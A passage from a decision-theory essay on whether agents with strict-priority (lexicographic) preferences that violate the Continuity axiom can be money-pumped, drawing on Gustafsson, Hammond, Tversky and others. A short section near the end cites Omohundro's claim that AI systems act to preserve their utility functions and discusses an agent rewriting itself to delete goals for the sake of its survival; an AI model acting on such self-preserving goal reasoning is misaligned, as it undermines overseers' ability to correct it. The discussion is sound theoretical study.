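Comparing the agent with an expected utility maximiser leads to the same conclusion. In the coin example, a maximiser that valued its life at more than about $1 trillion would rank the three plans in the same order. Any finite tree has a largest difference in money between two plans and a smallest non-zero difference in the chance of survival. A maximiser that values survival at more than the largest money difference divided by the smallest survival difference makes the same choices throughout the tree as the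 (survival, money) agent. A finite money pump that worked on the (survival, money) agent would therefore also work on this maximiser, which satisfies all four axioms.

### An agent that fears every bad outcome

The proof also covers much stranger agents. Gustafsson's example is a rule called Stochastic Leximin, for which he refers to an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk, *Pumping Discontinuity* (2020). An agent that follows the rule prefers whichever prospect has the smaller chance of the worst outcome. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on upwards. (Gustafsson's printed definition has an inequality the wrong way round, which would make the agent seek out the worst outcome.)

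Suppose a student ranks the exam grades A, C, D and F this way. The student prefers a certain D to any gamble between an A and an F, however unlikely the F, and a certain C to any gamble between an A and a D. This student commits a pessimist violation of Continuity for any three of these grades, whereas the (survival, money) agent commits one only when its survival is at stake.

The student nevertheless maximizes lexicographic expected utility. The first utility function gives an F the value −1 and every other grade 0, so its expected value is minus the chance of an F. The second does the same for a D and the third for a C. The student's preferences are therefore complete, transitive and independent, and the proof shows that nobody can lead the student to a sure loss in a finite tree.

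Few people would want such preferences. Suppose a patient who follows the rule has a 20% chance of going blind and could halve it with a treatment that costs $1, payable whether or not it works. Being blind and a dollar poorer is slightly worse than being blind, so paying creates a 10% chance of a new worst outcome. The patient refuses the treatment because refusing avoids that outcome altogether. Immunity to sure losses is therefore not enough to make a set of preferences sensible.

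### What consistent behaviour implies

The principles from which the economist Peter Hammond derives Independence, but not Continuity, concern behaviour in decision trees. Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) considers rules that pick out the acceptable options at every choice in a tree. A rule may accept several options but must always accept at least one. As Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out the theory for known probabilities, the rule has to meet three conditions:

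- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite decision tree with the given outcomes, provided that all its chance events have positive probability.
- *Consistency.* The rule accepts the same options at a choice whether that choice comes late in a large tree or begins a tree of its own.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same prospects available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same prospects in both.

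Hammond uses these conditions to derive a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies Independence. For Independence, suppose the rule accepts only X when the options are X and Y. Suppose also that the agent faces this choice only if a chance event with probability p occurs, and gets Z otherwise. By consistency, the rule still accepts only X, so the agent gets XpZ, the prospect of X with probability p and Z otherwise. A different tree asks the agent to choose between XpZ and YpZ at the outset. Both trees make the same two prospects available, so by consequentialism the agent must choose XpZ there too.

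The victim of the die roll fails this test. They choose BpC over ApC when they have to decide before the roll, but A over B when they can wait until after it.

Hammond also proves the converse, that any complete and transitive ordering satisfying Independence generates behaviour meeting all three conditions. The conditions therefore can't imply Continuity. In his three-outcome counterexample, the agent ranks prospects by the probability of the best outcome and uses the probability of the second-best only to break ties. This is an optimist violation, since the agent prefers any chance of the best outcome to getting the second-best for certain, yet the agent's behaviour is consistent in every finite tree.

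To get from there to expected utility, Hammond adds the condition that behaviour vary continuously with the probabilities. In the 1992 paper he calls this axiom "minor but necessary". It is necessary, but it is minor only for someone who already doubts that any outcome deserves strict priority, and the other three conditions give no reason for that doubt.

Critics can reject the other conditions, especially Consequentialism, which seems to leave out regret, promises and past decisions. Hammond answers by counting anything that ought to affect a decision as part of its consequences. This makes Consequentialism easier to accept, but it doesn't support Continuity, because an agent can still give some outcomes absolute priority over others, however fully the outcomes are described.

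### Coherent bets

The theory of desirable gambles, a general account of betting under uncertainty, draws the same line. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, describe an agent who states which gambles she would accept, where a gamble specifies how much utility she gains or loses in each possible state. Her set of acceptable gambles is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

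- She accepts every gamble that might gain her something and can't lose her anything.
- The set doesn't include the gamble that pays zero in every state.
- If she accepts a gamble, she accepts any positive multiple of it.
- If she accepts two gambles, she accepts their sum.

Together these conditions rule out any combination of accepted gambles that might lose her something and can't gain her anything. If there were such a combination, she would also accept its opposite, which might gain her something and can't lose her anything, and the two would sum to the zero gamble.

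Openness is the further condition that if she accepts a gamble on which she could lose something, she would still accept it after paying some small fixed fee. This is the theory's Archimedean condition, and coherence doesn't require it.

Suppose an agent is offered gambles on a coin toss, where (h, t) pays h on heads and t on tails. She accepts a gamble if h + t is positive, or if h + t is zero and h is positive. In other words, she treats the coin as fair but breaks ties in favor of heads. This rule meets all four conditions. She accepts (1, −1), an even bet on heads, but refuses it if she has to pay a fee d, however small, because the payoffs 1 − d and −1 − d add up to −2d. She therefore violates openness, but no series of bets can lead her to a sure loss, because any combination of bets she accepts is itself a bet she accepts.

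Here the strict priority lies in the agent's beliefs, not her values, since she behaves as if heads were more likely, but by less than any positive number. Such agents fit a general result in *A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles* (2017), according to which coherent sets of gambles correspond exactly to sets of lexicographic probabilities, which are ranked lists of ordinary probability measures.

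Zaffalon and Miranda see a practical advantage in not requiring openness. Suppose someone's beliefs about people's heights and weights follow a bell curve. Any exact height then has probability zero, yet learning it should tell them a good deal about weight. If their acceptable gambles must form an open set, learning the exact height leaves them with no informative view about weight. A coherent set that isn't open can avoid this.

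*Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) says the Archimedean condition is meant to guarantee that "the real number system is expressive enough" to represent the agent's preferences. This is a reason for a theorist to assume the condition rather than for the agent to satisfy it.

### How far the immunity extends

The proof assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. If its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, it can be led to a sure loss of money whatever its priorities. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, explains the standard example. Suppose an agent gives Red a 30% chance of winning a race and Blue 30%, but gives "Red or Blue" only 50%. It will pay $30 for a $100 bet on each horse and sell a $100 bet on "Red or Blue" for $50. It loses $10 whichever horse wins, because the payouts on the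 bets cancel out. The (survival, money) agent would also lose money this way if its survival didn't depend on the bets, but the fault would lie in its beliefs.

The exploiter must also know no more than the agent. Someone who has already seen how a coin landed can win money from anyone who bets on it, but this does not show that the bettor is irrational.

If Independence held even when X and Y had zero probability, an agent would have to be indifferent between any X and Y, because both mixtures would simply be Z. Hammond therefore excludes branches with zero probability. In a later paper, he readmits them by giving them infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number, and the same three conditions still yield an ordering and Independence.

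The assumption that the agent reasons backward matters less than it seems to. Suppose the agent picks the best plan at the start and begins to follow it. If it later preferred another continuation, Independence would make the plan with that continuation better from the start, so the original plan wouldn't have been the best. An agent with strict priorities therefore never has to follow its plan against its current preferences, as resolute choice can require.

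Rabinowicz argues that money pumps work only against agents who make their decisions one at a time. Someone with cyclic preferences who decided on a whole series of trades at once would reject any series that left them worse off for certain. He concludes that the requirements these arguments support protect people who can't or don't decide everything at once. The (survival, money) agent needs no further safeguard, because it can make its decisions one at a time without being led to a sure loss.

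The restriction to finite trees is more substantial, since an infinite tree may have no last choice from which to reason backwards. Someone in an online discussion of lexicographic preferences tried to exploit this with a game in which a clock runs from 0 to 1 and the agent may say "stop" at any time t. It then gets nothing with probability t and 1 + t units of its most important good otherwise. If it never says "stop", it gets nothing. The idea was that the agent would always prefer to wait a little longer, and would end up with nothing when it could have had one unit for certain. But the expected amount of the good is

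(1 − t)(1 + t) = 1 − t²,

which falls as soon as the clock starts. The agent should say "stop" immediately, as the game's inventor conceded when another participant pointed this out.

Paying 1 + t units for certain at any time t before 1, and nothing at 1, repairs the game. Waiting a little longer is then always better, so there is no best time to stop. But the repaired game raises the same problem for an agent that satisfies Continuity. Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which an exploiter offers more and more money in an endless series of trades, and anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Nobody concludes from this that preferring more money to less is irrational. He also argues that backward reasoning can't require the agent to accept every offer, because the agent would then foresee the penalty at the first offer and refuse.

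Prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes raise a further difficulty that also doesn't depend on Continuity. In the St. Petersburg game, a ticket pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, so someone who values every dollar equally would pay to exchange any amount they won for a new ticket. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that such preferences violate a version of Independence for infinite mixtures.

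An agent can satisfy that stronger Independence without satisfying Continuity. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that such an agent's preferences correspond to a ranked list of utilities, as in Hausner's theorem, except that the list may be infinite and every utility on it must be bounded. An agent that puts survival first and cares about money only up to some limit can therefore meet the stronger requirement. An agent that would trade its life for enough money, and places no limit on the value of money, violates the requirement when it is offered a St. Petersburg gamble.

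## Is a nearly sure loss enough to show irrationality?

A finite series of offers can't lead an agent with strict priorities to a sure loss, but a single offer can get it to accept a loss with a probability as close to 1 as the exploiter likes. Gustafsson bases his argument for Continuity on these nearly sure losses, with one money pump for pessimists and another for optimists.

### Paying to remove a tiny risk, or to gain a tiny chance

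In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the (survival, money) agent has a probability q of living with $1,000 and otherwise dies with nothing. An exploiter offers to remove the risk of death for $5. Accepting raises the agent's chance of survival from q to 1, so it accepts for every q below 1. Even when the risk is one in a billion, it pays the $5 and almost certainly ends up with $5 less than if it had refused.

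The exploiter risks very little. If saving the agent's life would cost $1 million, promising to do so at these odds has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent. Repeating the trade 200 times, with a fresh risk each time, would take all of the agent's $1,000. But the loss wouldn't be sure, because there would be a one-in-5-million chance that one of the payments saved the agent's life.

Every pessimist violation leads to such a trade. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers B to ApC for every p below 1. As in the die-roll pump, Gustafsson assumes that the agent would still prefer A to B if A came with a small enough fee, ε. Call A with this fee A−. Since A− ≻ B and B ≻ ApC, Transitivity gives A− ≻ ApC for every p below 1. An agent that holds ApC will therefore pay the same fee ε to turn it into A, however small the chance of C.

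In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the agent pays for a chance of something better. Suppose the dying patient from the earlier example has an estate of $1,000, and the exploiter offers a treatment that costs $5 and works with probability q. Refusing has an expected (survival, money) value of (0, 1,000), and accepting has (q, 995), so the patient accepts whenever q is above 0.

An optimist prefers B to C, but prefers ApC to B for every p above 0. Some bonus is small enough that the optimist still prefers B to C plus the bonus. By Transitivity, the optimist prefers ApC to C plus the bonus, so an optimist who starts with C and the bonus will give up the bonus for any chance of A, however small.

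Gustafsson's other pumps rely on the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. For Continuity he needs a stronger rule, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Suppose the agent could have X by walking away from every offer. The stronger rule fixes a positive amount ε, such as $5, and also rules out plans that are *arbitrarily likely* to leave the agent with X minus ε. The amount has to be fixed because an ordinary expected utility maximiser will also pay to remove a tiny risk if the price is tiny too. (The wording fits the optimist's pump best. In the pessimist's, the agent gets A− for certain, and it is refusing that would almost certainly have given it A.)

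Gustafsson concedes that the stronger rule may not be as plausible as the ordinary one, but he still finds it compelling. His argument has an advantage over the other pumps because each Lexi pump consists of a single offer, so the agent doesn't have to predict its own later choices. Resolute choice doesn't help the agent avoid the pump either, because accepting is the plan it likes best from the start.

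### Hammond's argument from continuous behaviour

Gustafsson notes that his pumps resemble an argument in Hammond's chapter of the *Handbook of Utility Theory, Vol. I* (1998). That argument requires behaviour to be continuous. Hammond explains in his paper on non-Archimedean probabilities that this condition concerns decision trees that differ only in the probabilities of their chance events. If those probabilities approach a limit over a series of trees, an option that is acceptable in every tree of the series must also be acceptable in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

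Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers B to ApC for every p below 1. Choosing B over ApC is then acceptable however close p is to 1. When p reaches 1, ApC is simply A, so if the agent's behaviour is continuous, choosing B over A is also acceptable. This contradicts the agent's preference for A. An optimist instead prefers ApC to B for every p above 0. When p reaches 0, ApC is simply C, so continuous behaviour makes choosing C over B acceptable, although the agent prefers B.

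The (survival, money) agent also fails Hammond's 1992 version of the test, in which every branch of the tree keeps a positive probability in the limit. If the agent must choose between a 1/2 + d chance of survival with no money and a 1/2 chance of survival with $100 whether or not it survives, it takes the first option for every positive d, however small, and the second when d is 0. An expected utility maximiser also switches options as probabilities change, but it finds both acceptable at the switching point, whereas the (survival, money) agent has no point at which it finds both acceptable.

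Hammond admits that the motive for excluding discontinuities in a single person's decisions is "not entirely clear". The only motives he mentions are analytical convenience and a feeling that continuity is natural.

A better reason is that continuity limits the cost of mistakes about probabilities. Suppose an agent believes it faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of death when there is no risk. The (survival, money) agent would pay its whole $1,000 to remove the imaginary risk and gain nothing, even by its own ranking. An agent that values survival at $10 billion would waste about a cent at most. This is a practical advantage of continuous preferences, but the error is in the agent's beliefs. An agent that puts survival first will also think it much worse to overlook a real risk than to pay to remove an imaginary one.

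### One trade at a time

An agent that satisfies all four axioms can make the same trades. Take an expected utility maximiser whose utility is 10,000,000,000 × survival + money. Suppose it has $1,000 and faces a one-in-a-billion risk of dying with nothing. If it keeps the risk, its expected utility is

0.999999999 × (10,000,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 10,000,000,990.

If it pays $5 to remove the risk, its utility is

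10,000,000,000 + 995 = 10,000,000,995.

So it pays, and it is just as likely as the (survival, money) agent to have paid for nothing.

| Risk of death | Most the maximiser would pay to remove it | Does the maximiser pay $5? | Does the (survival, money) agent pay $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | About $100 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in a billion | About $10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10 billion | About $1 | No | Yes |
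| 1 in a trillion | About 1 cent | No | Yes |

The two agents start to differ at a risk of about one in 2 billion, but a maximiser that valued survival at $10 trillion would still pay $5 at a risk of one in a trillion. In any finite tree, a maximiser that values survival highly enough makes the same choice as the (survival, money) agent. Such maximisers differ from that agent only in the limit, because it never stops paying, however small the risk becomes.

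This creates a problem for the last step of Gustafsson's argument. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. But in any one situation the risk is a fixed number, so it can't be arbitrarily small. Limit Unexploitability therefore has to be a rule about how an agent's choices vary across situations.

The rule also has to be restricted to cases where the prize stays the same as its probability shrinks, as in Gustafsson's pumps. Otherwise, someone who values every dollar equally, without limit, would count as irrational even though their preferences satisfy all four axioms. This person would pay $5 for a 1-in-n chance of $10n, whatever n is, so as n grows, they become arbitrarily likely to end up $5 poorer.

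For the pessimist's pump, the rule then requires that if A ≻ A− ≻ C, where A− is A minus a fixed fee, ApC is better than A− for some p below 1. This is the first half of Continuity applied to A, A− and C. The corresponding rule for the optimist's pump is an instance of the second half, so the principle that was supposed to support Continuity is a special case of it.

The argument does show that an agent that violates Continuity anywhere also violates it where one of the differences at stake is only a small fee. This might be a problem for someone who rejects Continuity only when comparing momentous outcomes such as human extinction and a flourishing civilisation, but not for the person in Alchian's example, who already refuses any risk of death for a candy bar.

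### Is the agent being exploited?

The victims of ordinary money pumps lose by their own standards. In the die-roll example, the person who paid $100 would have preferred to keep the same gamble for free, and could have done so. The (survival, money) agent, by contrast, prefers what it buys to what it gives up. It may regret spending the $5 if it learns that it would have survived anyway, but people may also regret buying fire insurance if their house never burns down.

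Gustafsson himself rejects another pump for a similar reason. In that pump, someone with cyclic preferences ends up paying for one of three things they could have had for free, whatever they choose. He objects that the exploiter may have to hand over something for the money, and that the victim may end up with something they prefer to what they started with. Both objections apply to the Lexi pumps, since the exploiter may have to save the agent's life, but the difference is that this is extremely unlikely.

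But how likely the loss is doesn't seem to determine whether a trade is exploitative. Gustafsson also accepts pumps in which the exploiter collects the money only with some probability, because the exploiter still risks nothing. Giving away a one-in-a-million chance of a dollar for nothing is a mistake, even though it will almost certainly cost you nothing. In a Lexi pump, the agent almost certainly loses $5 but gets something it values more in return.

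### Infinite differences

Gustafsson considers the objection that an agent might prefer A to C by an infinite amount. Paying $5 for a tiny chance of A would then be the best choice given its preferences. He replies that such an agent should presumably be willing to pay any finite amount for the chance, "which seems fanatic".

The (survival, money) agent would hand over its whole $1,000. But the maximiser that values survival at $10 billion would do the same to remove any risk above about one in 10 million, and expected utility theory permits that. Gustafsson grants in a footnote that infinite differences might justify such fanatical behaviour. He concludes that his argument seems compelling if the agent has no infinite differences that rationality allows.

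The number of agents this leaves depends on what counts as an infinite difference. In Hausner's ranked lists of utilities, a difference in a higher component outweighs any multiple of a difference in a lower one, so every agent that violates only Continuity has infinite differences in this sense. The argument works against such agents only if rationality forbids infinite differences, which is the point in dispute.

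One could instead look for infinite differences in choices between sure outcomes. The (survival, money) agent wouldn't accept certain death for any sum of money. But the student who ranks exam prospects by Stochastic Leximin may well put a price on grades. Suppose the student would pay up to $200 to turn a sure D into a sure C. If they have a C with a one-in-a-billion risk of a D, they will still pay $199 to remove the risk, because they look first at the chance of the worst outcome, and a D is worse than a C with $199 less. So the student will pay as much to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a D as to remove a sure D.

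Most people would call this a mistake, and the student can't reply that a D is infinitely worse than a C, because the student has already priced the difference at $200. No ordinary money pump works on the student in a finite tree, so the Lexi-Pessimist Pump does expose a fault here that the others miss. But it relies on the judgement that the price should fall with the risk, which someone who puts survival above money doesn't share.

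### The continuity assumption in other money pumps

Money pumps for the other axioms also rely on a form of continuity, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which was the assumption behind the fee in the pessimist's pump. Under this principle, an agent who strictly prefers X to Y must still prefer some souring of X to Y. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers X must prefer it by some margin. Without this assumption, an agent could escape money pumps by preferring not to pay for anything.

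Consider a traveller who puts money first and cares about train seats only when the cost is the same. The traveller prefers the aisle seat to the middle seat, the middle seat to the window seat, and the window seat to the aisle seat. One of Gustafsson's pumps for cyclic preferences would work as follows. The traveller has the aisle seat, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. The exploiter offers to go away for one cent, leaving the traveller in the aisle seat.
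2. If the traveller refuses, the exploiter offers to swap the aisle seat for the middle seat.
3. If the traveller refuses again, the exploiter offers to swap it for the window seat.

At the third offer, the traveller would take the window seat. The second offer therefore amounts to a choice between the middle seat and the window seat, and the traveller would take the middle seat. So the first offer amounts to a choice between paying a cent for the aisle seat and getting the middle seat for free. Someone who cared enough about seats would pay the cent, although they could have kept the aisle seat for free by refusing all three offers. The traveller puts money first, so they refuse the first offer and end up in the middle seat without paying anything.

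An exploiter might try to take something else from the traveller. If the traveller would prefer an aisle seat with slightly thinner padding to the middle seat, the exploiter could take some padding in exchange for the aisle seat. But suppose the seats can't vary in this way and the traveller cares only about which seat they get. Then the traveller wouldn't prefer any worsened version of the aisle seat to the middle seat, so the exploiter has nothing to take.

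For agents who care only about things that come in fixed units, Gustafsson suggests a probabilistic version of the assumption, which requires only that some gamble between X and a souring of X be better than Y. A gamble on losing a cent doesn't help with the traveller, because any chance of losing it lowers expected money. This version also relies on part of the disputed axiom. If X ≻ Y ≻ X−, the guarantee that XpX− is better than Y for some p comes from the first half of Continuity.

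The traveller's preferences violate Transitivity, but because they give money strict priority, they won't pay to trade. A money pump works only on someone who is willing to pay, so it can't show that this priority is irrational. That must be shown some other way before a pump can be used against the traveller. The pumps for the other axioms therefore depend on an intuition about small amounts, much as Gustafsson's argument for Continuity does.

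But the money pumps for the other three axioms need a much weaker intuition, which is only that every preference should remain after a small enough loss of something the agent cares about. The (survival, money) agent meets this condition. If it prefers X to Y because of survival, no loss of money changes its preference, and if it prefers X because of money, a loss smaller than the difference doesn't change it either. An agent can rank any number of goods in strict order of priority and still meet the condition, as long as the lowest-ranked good comes in arbitrarily small amounts. Someone who rejects Continuity can therefore accept these money pumps without putting a price on survival.

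## Would an agent with strict priorities ever act on its lower goals?

The (survival, money) agent chooses based on money only when two options give it exactly the same chance of survival. Critics object that this almost never happens, so the agent might as well care about survival alone.

Suppose the agent has two job offers. One pays $1 million a year and gives it a 99.9% chance of surviving the year. The other pays nothing, but its chance of survival is higher by one in a trillion. (These figures already include any safety that the money could buy.) The expected values are

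(0.999000000000, 1,000,000) and (0.999000000001, 0),

so the agent takes the unpaid job. At the official US value of a statistical life, the extra safety is worth about a seven-hundredth of a cent. If all 8 billion people on Earth made the same choice, they would give up $8 quadrillion a year and save, on average, less than a hundredth of a life.

Money would affect the choice only if both options gave exactly the same chance of survival. Those chances depend on the commute, the stairs, colleagues with colds and many other things, which are very unlikely to balance exactly. If chances of survival vary smoothly from one option to the next, the probability of an exact tie is zero. One commenter on *VNM expected utility theory* wrote that once there is a higher goal, the lower ones "stop being relevant to your decisions", however precise the algorithm.

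Imprecise calculation can also hide the few ties that do occur. In the standard arithmetic of most programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly higher than 0.3. An agent that calculated one option's chance of survival as 0.1 + 0.2 and another's as 0.3 could judge the first option safer, even though the chances are equal, and give up any amount of money for it.

### Where exact ties come from

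Two options can tie on an agent's top priority even if the agent has only a rough idea of the probabilities involved. For example, a retired engineer might care most about the success of a space probe that is now permanently out of radio contact. The engineer may be unsure whether the probe's chance of success is 60% or 70%, but nothing the engineer does next can change it, so every later choice depends on lower goals.

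Symmetry can also leave a choice to the agent's lower goals. Suppose one of two identical boxes contains the antidote to a poison, and the agent has no evidence about which. Each box gives it the same chance of survival, so it should buy the cheaper one, provided the price isn't a clue to which box holds the antidote.

Ties are also common when options come in a few fixed grades, as when two computers have exactly the same amount of memory. *Representation and inference lexicographic preference models and their variants* studied preferences among personal computers and found that two-thirds of the subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, although only one in five used the standard one.

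*Optimization in multiple-objective linear programming problems with pre-emptive priorities* points out that planners who use mathematical models often find many solutions that are equally good by their main objective. They can then choose among these by a second or third objective. Suppose a charity can deliver ten tonnes of food to two villages and wants above all to deliver as much as possible. Every way of dividing the ten tonnes meets that goal equally well, so the charity can pick the cheapest.

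Many such models also give each goal a target. A farmer might want an income of at least $10,000, then at least 20 hours of leisure a week, then an income of at least $12,000. All plans that reach $10,000 tie on the first goal, so the farmer chooses among them by leisure. *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming* (Amador Hidalgo and Romero, 1989) examined 20 published models and found that almost 26% of the priority levels made no difference. The rest did, so lower goals often affect the choice in these models.

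But many of these ties exist only because the model leaves something out. If lorries break down on 0.1% of trips to one village and 0.2% of trips to the other, the charity can expect to deliver slightly more by sending everything to the first village. With strict priorities, it would have to do that however much this set back its lower goals. This is one reason to treat strict priorities as a useful shortcut rather than an exact rule. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) says that people often see them this way.

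Even if the agent never acted on its lower goals, that wouldn't make it inconsistent. Someone who cares only about survival satisfies all four axioms, and adding lower goals to break exact ties doesn't introduce a contradiction. Some election laws settle exact ties by drawing lots, and it's no objection to those laws that ties are rare.

The (survival, money) agent also violates Continuity only when at least two of the options give exactly the same chance of survival. If A, B and C all give different chances, some gamble between A and C gives a higher chance than B and another gives a lower one, as the axiom requires. If such ties never occurred, the agent would never face three options over which it violated the axiom. The dispute about Continuity would then matter less in practice, but the absence of ties wouldn't give the agent a reason to obey the axiom.

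### Would the agent delete its lower goals?

Maintaining a goal takes some effort even if the goal never affects a decision. A participant in an online discussion of lexicographic preferences argued that an agent with such preferences would probably want to rewrite itself to consider only its first goal, because making decisions takes effort.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that AI systems will generally act to preserve their utility functions, since the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep pursuing it. A system might delete the parts it doesn't expect to use if its utility function takes up a lot of storage, but he thinks this is unlikely.

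The (survival, money) agent has a reason to keep caring about money, because a successor that ignored money would waste it whenever two options tied on survival. But any effect on survival overrides this reason. Suppose that keeping its second goal would earn the agent an extra $10 million over its lifetime, but would slow its reactions enough to raise its risk of death by one in a trillion. The agent would delete the goal, whereas an expected utility maximiser that valued its life at $14.2 million would keep it.

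But if rewriting itself to remove the goal carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of a fatal error and keeping the goal carried none, the agent would keep it even if it never expected to act on it. The money matters only if both choices are equally safe, in which case the agent keeps the goal as long as it brings in more than it costs.

So some of these agents may delete their lower goals, as the self-deletion argument claims. They would then care only about survival and therefore satisfy Continuity. But this doesn't show that their earlier preferences were irrational. A parent might give up their love of music to save their child's life without thinking it had been a mistake to love music. An expected utility maximiser would also delete one of its goals if doing so raised its expected utility.

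### Treating near-ties as ties

The agent could choose based on money whenever two options are almost equally safe. A commenter on *VNM expected utility theory* compared this to a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. In theory the coffee never quite gets there, but the difference eventually becomes too small to distinguish from random variation.

Suppose the agent treats differences in survival of up to 0.01 as ties, and has three options, with money in thousands of dollars:

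- X = (0.900, 3)
- Y = (0.906, 2)
- Z = (0.912, 1)

X and Y differ by only 0.006 in probability of survival, so the agent prefers X to Y because X pays more. It prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 0.012, which is too much for the agent to ignore, so it prefers Z to X, which makes its preferences circular.

An exploiter can therefore charge the agent for trading X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X, like the candidate with the three job contracts. Looking ahead doesn't protect the agent from this, because Gustafsson's money pump for the train traveller also works here. The traveller escaped by refusing to pay even a cent for a better seat, but this agent will pay $5 to keep X rather than end up with Y.

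If the agent starts out certain to survive and judges each trade separately, it will accept $1 to lower its chance of survival by half a percentage point, because it ignores differences that small. After 200 such trades it has $200 and is certain to die, even though it would have refused any sum for a single two-point reduction.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who wants the most intelligent applicant but chooses by experience if two applicants' IQ scores are within three points. He notes that this kind of rule is especially appealing when the scores are unreliable.

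However, unreliable scores don't justify the rule for an employer who really puts intelligence first. Other things being equal, an applicant who scores two points higher on an unreliable test is still slightly more likely to be the brighter one. By hiring the more experienced applicant, the employer trades some expected intelligence for experience, which strict priority forbids. Similarly, one reply to the coffee example is that the rational response to noise is to think harder, to make sure the first goal isn't sacrificed, unless something like a time limit prevents it.

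Tversky also tested whether people choose in this way. He offered Harvard undergraduates gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prizes fell from $5 to $4. He expected some of them to choose the bigger prize when the chances were close, but the likelier win when the chances were far apart. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed to choose like this and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences.

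The agent could avoid cycles by rounding each chance of survival to the nearest hundredth before comparing them. X then has a survival score of 0.90, while Y and Z both have 0.91, so the agent prefers Y to Z and both to X. But rounding violates Independence. If the agent has only a 50% chance of getting its choice between X and Y, and otherwise dies with nothing, its chance of survival is 0.450 with X and 0.453 with Y. Both round to 0.45, so the agent now prefers X because it offers more money. Rounding also leaves sharp boundaries, so the difference between 0.90499 and 0.90501 still outweighs any sum of money.

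### Capping the first goal

Money can also affect the agent's choices if the agent treats some chance of survival as high enough. Suppose it counts any chance above 0.8 as 0.8 and uses money to break ties. Its preferences are then complete and transitive. It prefers (0.8, 1) to (0.9, 0), because it counts both chances as 0.8 and the first option comes with $1,000.

Now mix each option half-and-half with (0.7, 0):

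| Option | On its own | Mixed with (0.7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| More survival | (0.9, 0) | (0.80, 0) |
| More money | (0.8, 1) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Which the agent prefers | More money | More survival |

The second mixture falls below the cap, so the agent now chooses based on survival. Its preference has reversed, which violates Independence and exposes it to the same kind of trap as the die roll. Suppose it faces a coin toss that gives it (0.9, 0) on heads and (0.7, 0) on tails, and an exploiter plans to offer it (0.8, 1) in exchange for (0.9, 0) if the coin lands heads. The agent knows that it would accept, and that this would lower its overall chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.75, so before the toss it will pay the exploiter $100 not to make the offer.

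The person who treats $30,000 as the least they need for a satisfactory life has a cap but doesn't violate Independence, because they cap the income in each outcome before taking the average, whereas the agent above caps the average itself. But even the tiniest risk of falling a dollar short outweighs this person's lower goals, so those goals rarely matter in a world where little is guaranteed. This kind of cap doesn't help the (survival, money) agent, because each outcome scores either 1 or 0 for survival.

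### Ignoring small risks

Philosophers, including Smith and Jackson (2006) in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, press the same objection against absolute moral rules. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that a rule against punishing the innocent would forbid every conviction if any risk of error counted, and would almost never apply if only certainty counted. If the rule instead applies above some threshold of risk, two acts that are each permissible can be forbidden together. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that some types of absolutist theory can't avoid such conflicts, but defends other types.

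One proposal is to ignore very small risks. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, at a 1-in-100-million risk of causing a death. If a death counts as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1), the drive has an expected value of (−0.00000001, 0), which is worse than leaving the friend with the headache. But someone who ignores risks below 1 in 50 million can treat the drive as (0, 0) and go.

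A threshold of this kind also conflicts with Independence. Suppose a longer drive carries a 1-in-25-million risk, which is too high to ignore, so the person refuses to make it. Now suppose they will make the drive only if two coins both land heads. Before the toss, the risk is 1 in 100 million, so they want to go. If both coins land heads, the risk becomes 1 in 25 million, and they no longer want to. An exploiter can take advantage of this change of mind, as with the die roll.

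The effect of the threshold also depends on how the agent divides the possibilities into outcomes. In Smith's example, a pile of painkillers contains a few poisoned pills. Suppose there are 100 million pills and ten are poisoned. If picking any poisoned pill counts as a single outcome, its probability is 1 in 10 million, too high to ignore. If the ten poisoned pills count as ten outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the agent may ignore them all. And if every pill in the pile counts separately, the agent may ignore every outcome, which leaves nothing to compare.

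Smith therefore suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are just improbable. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need such an explanation. Randomly picking a poisoned pill from a pile would not, even if the pile were huge, so nobody may ignore that risk. He admits that a likely outcome could sometimes count as abnormal, which he finds troubling.

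He also notes that new evidence can change which outcomes one may ignore, which gives an exploiter another way to exploit an agent. Suppose a driver ignores the risk of a fatal accident but would stop ignoring it if a warning light came on, which has a 1% chance. An exploiter offers to go away for $5. If the driver declines and the light comes on, the exploiter will offer a safe taxi for $1,000. The driver knows that they would then take the taxi. Because they currently ignore the risk of an accident, they see only a 1% chance of wasting $1,000, and they pay the $5 to avoid it. They could have made the same drive for free by declining both offers.

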